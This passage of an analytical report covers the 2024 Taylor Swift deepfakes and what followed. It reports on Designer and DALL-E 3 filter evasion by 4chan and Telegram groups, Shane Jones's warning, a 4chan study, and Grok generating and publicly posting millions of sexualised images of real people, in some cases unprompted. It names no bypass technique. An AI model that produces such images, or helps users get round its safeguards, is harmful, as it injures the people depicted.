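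Microsoft was better placed than anyone else to determine whether its tools had made the images, because its servers had handled every request and Bing's version of DALL-E 3 was meant to leave an invisible watermark in each picture. It is not clear from the published statements whether the company looked for that watermark in the Swift images, or whether it still had records from early January to search. A missing watermark might prove little, since copying or editing a picture can sometimes remove one.

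OpenAI denied that its tools were involved, but news outlets reported the scope of the denial differently. The New York Times reported OpenAI as saying that the images were not made with its tools. CBS News reported it as saying that they were not made with ChatGPT or its application programming interface (API), which outside developers use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Both outlets were probably describing one statement, because their articles go on to mention the same safeguards and filtering of DALL-E's training data. The CBS version is probably closer to what OpenAI wrote because it is more specific.

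The difference matters because Designer used OpenAI's technology but was a Microsoft product. If OpenAI denied only that people had used ChatGPT or its API, an image made with Designer would not contradict the denial. The broader wording might also leave Designer out, depending on whether OpenAI counted it among its own tools. The denial makes ChatGPT an unlikely source but is little evidence against Designer.

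GeekWire reported on a letter from Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, to Washington state's attorney general and members of Congress. Jones had earlier urged OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3 from public use, and he called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had feared. His warning makes it more plausible that someone could have made such images with a DALL-E 3 product, but he does not claim in the passage GeekWire quoted that he had traced them to one.

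Designer is still the most likely source of the images, because three separate investigations found people in these communities using it or trying to get around its filters. It probably made at least some of the viral images, but the evidence that it made all of them is much weaker.

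## What the companies changed and what the groups did next, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft changed Designer within days, although it said it had no evidence that anyone had used the tool to make the images. On Friday 26 January it told 404 Media that it was investigating and taking "appropriate action". The following week, the site reported that Designer had new protections. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft said it had strengthened its existing safety systems "out of extreme caution".

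The statement named no particular change, which was sensible because a list of newly blocked words would have shown people which ones to avoid. But without details, outsiders could not tell whether Microsoft had only blocked a few more words or had improved its check on finished pictures, which works however the prompt is worded.

On 30 January NBC was due to broadcast an interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the Swift images. He called deepfakes "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act". In the published part of the transcript he spoke about the problem in general and did not say whether Microsoft's tool had contributed to it.

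### Shane Jones's warning

Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who cited the Swift images in his letter of 30 January, had been trying to raise the alarm for two months. By his account, he found a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards and told his managers on 1 December 2023. They had him report it through the company's internal system for security incidents. The team there closed the case the same day, explaining that it watched for threats to Microsoft's own network and user accounts, and suggested that he try OpenAI's website.

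Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why later. He deleted it and says he never received an explanation.

Microsoft told GeekWire that the techniques Jones had shared did not bypass the filters in any of its image generators, and OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. Microsoft also said that he should have used its internal channels before going public. Jones responded by showing the reply he had received when he used those channels.

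Jones has the stronger case on that last point, because Microsoft, through its incident system, had treated a warning about harmful pictures as someone else's responsibility. The technical dispute is harder to settle. Nobody published the technique (rightly), so outsiders could not test it, and Microsoft did not say when it ran its own tests. If it ran them after strengthening its filters in late January, they would show little about whether the technique worked in December. The model itself may also have produced harmful pictures that the filters around it caught, in which case Jones could be right about DALL-E 3 and the companies right about their products.

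Even if Jones's technique did fail, the people on 4chan and Telegram were using their own methods. The companies' denials covered what he had sent them, but his broader complaint was that the model was unsafe to release. Fortune (2024) reported that he took this complaint to Microsoft's board and US regulators in letters on 6 March. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to comment further.

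### 4chan in 2026

During the Winter Olympics of February 2026, 4chan users made fake sexual images of female athletes. López G. found that they had adapted to tighter restrictions on mainstream tools by running models themselves. Graphika had watched these boards for several years, so she was well placed to notice a change, although her report does not include a count of the users who switched. The restrictions may still have deterred some people, because running a model takes more effort than using a free website.

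A much larger study, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), examined posts from about the same time on 4chan's Adult Requests board, where users ask others to make sexual images of a chosen person. Over 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March, the researchers, from the German information security centre CISPA, collected 3,661 archived threads with 80,366 posts. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people.

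They could not inspect that many files by hand, so they first used software to discard still images that were not sexually explicit. They then used a commercial detector to pick out wholly AI-generated pictures and their own classifier to look for real photographs in which AI had removed the clothing.

| Type of item | How the researchers identified it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic images | Commercial AI-image detector | 13,539 |
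| Altered photographs | Classifier built for the study | 2,363 |
| Videos | All counted, after a manual check of 200 | 8,203 |

The total is probably about right. More than 98% of the 200 videos were AI-made sexual content, so counting every video would have wrongly added only about 160. The researchers' own classifier is less well tested because they built it from just 206 images, but it supplied only a tenth of the items.

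The study's main finding is that 55.8% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities. This figure depends on another classifier, in which one AI agent identified possible celebrities and a second checked its answers. The classifier was correct on about 88% of 100 test images. If the 12% that were errors all ran in one direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. Errors usually cancel out to some extent, so non-celebrities were probably, though not certainly, the majority. The researchers added the second agent to stop the first from mistaking ordinary people for celebrities, but it may well have been too cautious and classified some minor celebrities as non-celebrities.

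The requests show the same pattern, however. Cui and colleagues found nearly three times as many requests for non-celebrities as for celebrities. They counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities, so the non-celebrity group is narrower than it might sound.

They contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies and describe a shift towards private people. Some shift is plausible, because newer tools need only one photograph of the target. But the earlier research included a deepfake marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, so much of the gap may come from the rules of the places studied.

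Open-weight models made most of the material. The detector attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, 15.3% to a second family of models, and 66.5% of the videos to a single open-weight model. These figures are estimates, and they exclude altered photographs, whose source the detector could not reliably identify. The researchers saw people get around the restrictions of general-purpose commercial services in only a small number of cases.

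The study covered a different kind of community from the 2024 challenge, so it can't show that 4chan users gave up on Designer and moved to open-weight models. Members of the 2024 thread set out to beat mainstream filters, so they used mainstream tools. People on the Adult Requests board wanted a picture of a particular person and had no reason to care how somebody made it. Some of them may never have used Designer, since open-weight models were already driving the undressing trade in 2023. Graphika also didn't publish a count of the 2024 thread's images by tool or by target that could be compared with the new figures. The case that users changed tools therefore depends on López G.'s observations over time.

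Deleting the open-weight models has not worked well either. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the explicit models shared on the board came through one archive, and that 63% of the models in it had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. Microsoft could change Designer for every user at once, but nobody can change the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

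### Telegram and Grok

In 2026, people on Telegram were still finding ways around the safeguards of commercial AI tools. 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg reported on one group that did this with products including Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a blog post about the report, quotes him as saying he had followed "this Telegram community for a couple of years".

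That would take his observation back to roughly the time of the Swift images, and the same news site had found the 2024 group. It is quite possible that the two groups are the same or share members, but nothing published so far establishes this. The quoted passage does not identify the group as the one from 2024, and "community" could refer to several groups whose membership changed over the years.

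Judging from the methods he saw, Maiberg thought Grok's problem would get a lot worse before it got better. Some of the people exchanging tips on Telegram disliked the attention Grok was getting. The publication Indicator quoted one who complained that too many people were using the chatbot openly under women's posts and would ruin it for everyone. The user wanted them to do it in private groups instead, evidently expecting publicity to bring restrictions, as it had with Designer.

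### When X supplied the generator

Other people's fakes had spread on X in January 2024, and by August 2025 the platform was closely tied to a tool that could make them. xAI had just released Grok Imagine, which let paying users generate pictures and videos. The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) reported that the tool had produced nude deepfakes of Swift. Hawkinson's *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (2025) said the prompt did not have to mention nudity.

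The reporter had chosen a setting called "spicy", so some sexual content was to be expected, but any check for whether the video showed a real person failed. One newsroom's test isn't enough to establish how often this happened. Still, the reporter needed none of the trial and error that 4chan users had spent weeks on.

The problem became far larger at the end of the year. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature that let users ask Grok's public account to alter real photographs. The account posted the results publicly, and many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Over the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times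 analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, analysed a random sample of 20,000 with help from AI. AI Forensics (2026) collected a separate 20,000, mostly from before the peak.

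| Group | Period of images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample of 20,000. It applied that share to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in the period and estimated a total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That figure is too exact, but the method is sound if the sample was random, and the margin of error would then be about 30,000 either way. CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives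 a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as sexualised. CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million covers many pictures much milder than the explicit Swift images, and presumably some that people had requested of themselves. It is therefore not a count of non-consensual intimate images. The three estimates still agree better than they first appear to. AI Forensics classed 81% of the scantily dressed people in its images as women, which is about 43% of all its images, close to The New York Times' 41%.

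Swift was again among the people depicted, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, which cited CCDH. This time she was one of a great many people, and AI Forensics found public figures in only 6% of the images it examined.

In 2024, people had to make images with one company's tool and then post them on X. Grok later combined these steps, often posting the image in a reply where the woman pictured would see it. Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, said earlier undressing tools had never had such distribution or ease of use.

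Removing posts after a complaint also had almost no chance of keeping up. Over the nine days, Grok posted an average of about 20,000 images an hour, all of them new, so hash matching could not catch them. But X could now reduce the supply at the source, which it could not do in 2024, and it did not need to trace the images to know which tool had made them.

X was slow to use that power. It restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, according to The New York Times (The Independent gives the 9th), which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said it would stop Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users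 could still make sexual images in private.

The company also had a commercial reason to hesitate over switching off the tool, because it profits from traffic on X. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever. He did not mention the images, and other news could have contributed. Microsoft had no such reason to hesitate with Designer, because it gained nothing when pictures spread on X.

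Months later, sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against tools that undress people in images. A judge refused xAI's request to suspend the law immediately, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, so the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who is no admirer of Musk, thought xAI had a good case because the ban also covered images made with the subject's consent.

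### The DEFIANCE Act and the Take It Down Act

On 30 January 2024, while the Swift images were still in the news, US senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or knowingly share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it that July, but the House of Representatives did not take it up before the session ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and sent it to the House. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish NCII, whether real or AI-made (IAPP). In September 2026 the first person convicted under it received 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, so his sentence gives little idea of what someone would get for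 a celebrity deepfake alone.

Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC (2026) enforces this part and sent reminders to 15 companies, including X and Microsoft. It has since warned 12 providers of undressing tools that they face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked the public to report platforms that miss the deadline. X took down the most-viewed Swift post after about 17 hours, so it would have met the deadline even if she had complained as soon as the post appeared. At its average rate, the post would have drawn about 127 million views in 48 hours. The fans' reports would probably not have started the 48-hour period, since the request has to come from the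 victim or someone acting for her. The Act would have been more useful against the copies, and for people such as the 17-year-old actress in Hickenlooper's letter. Cole reports that free-speech advocates object to the short deadline because it invites false complaints and the removal of lawful posts.
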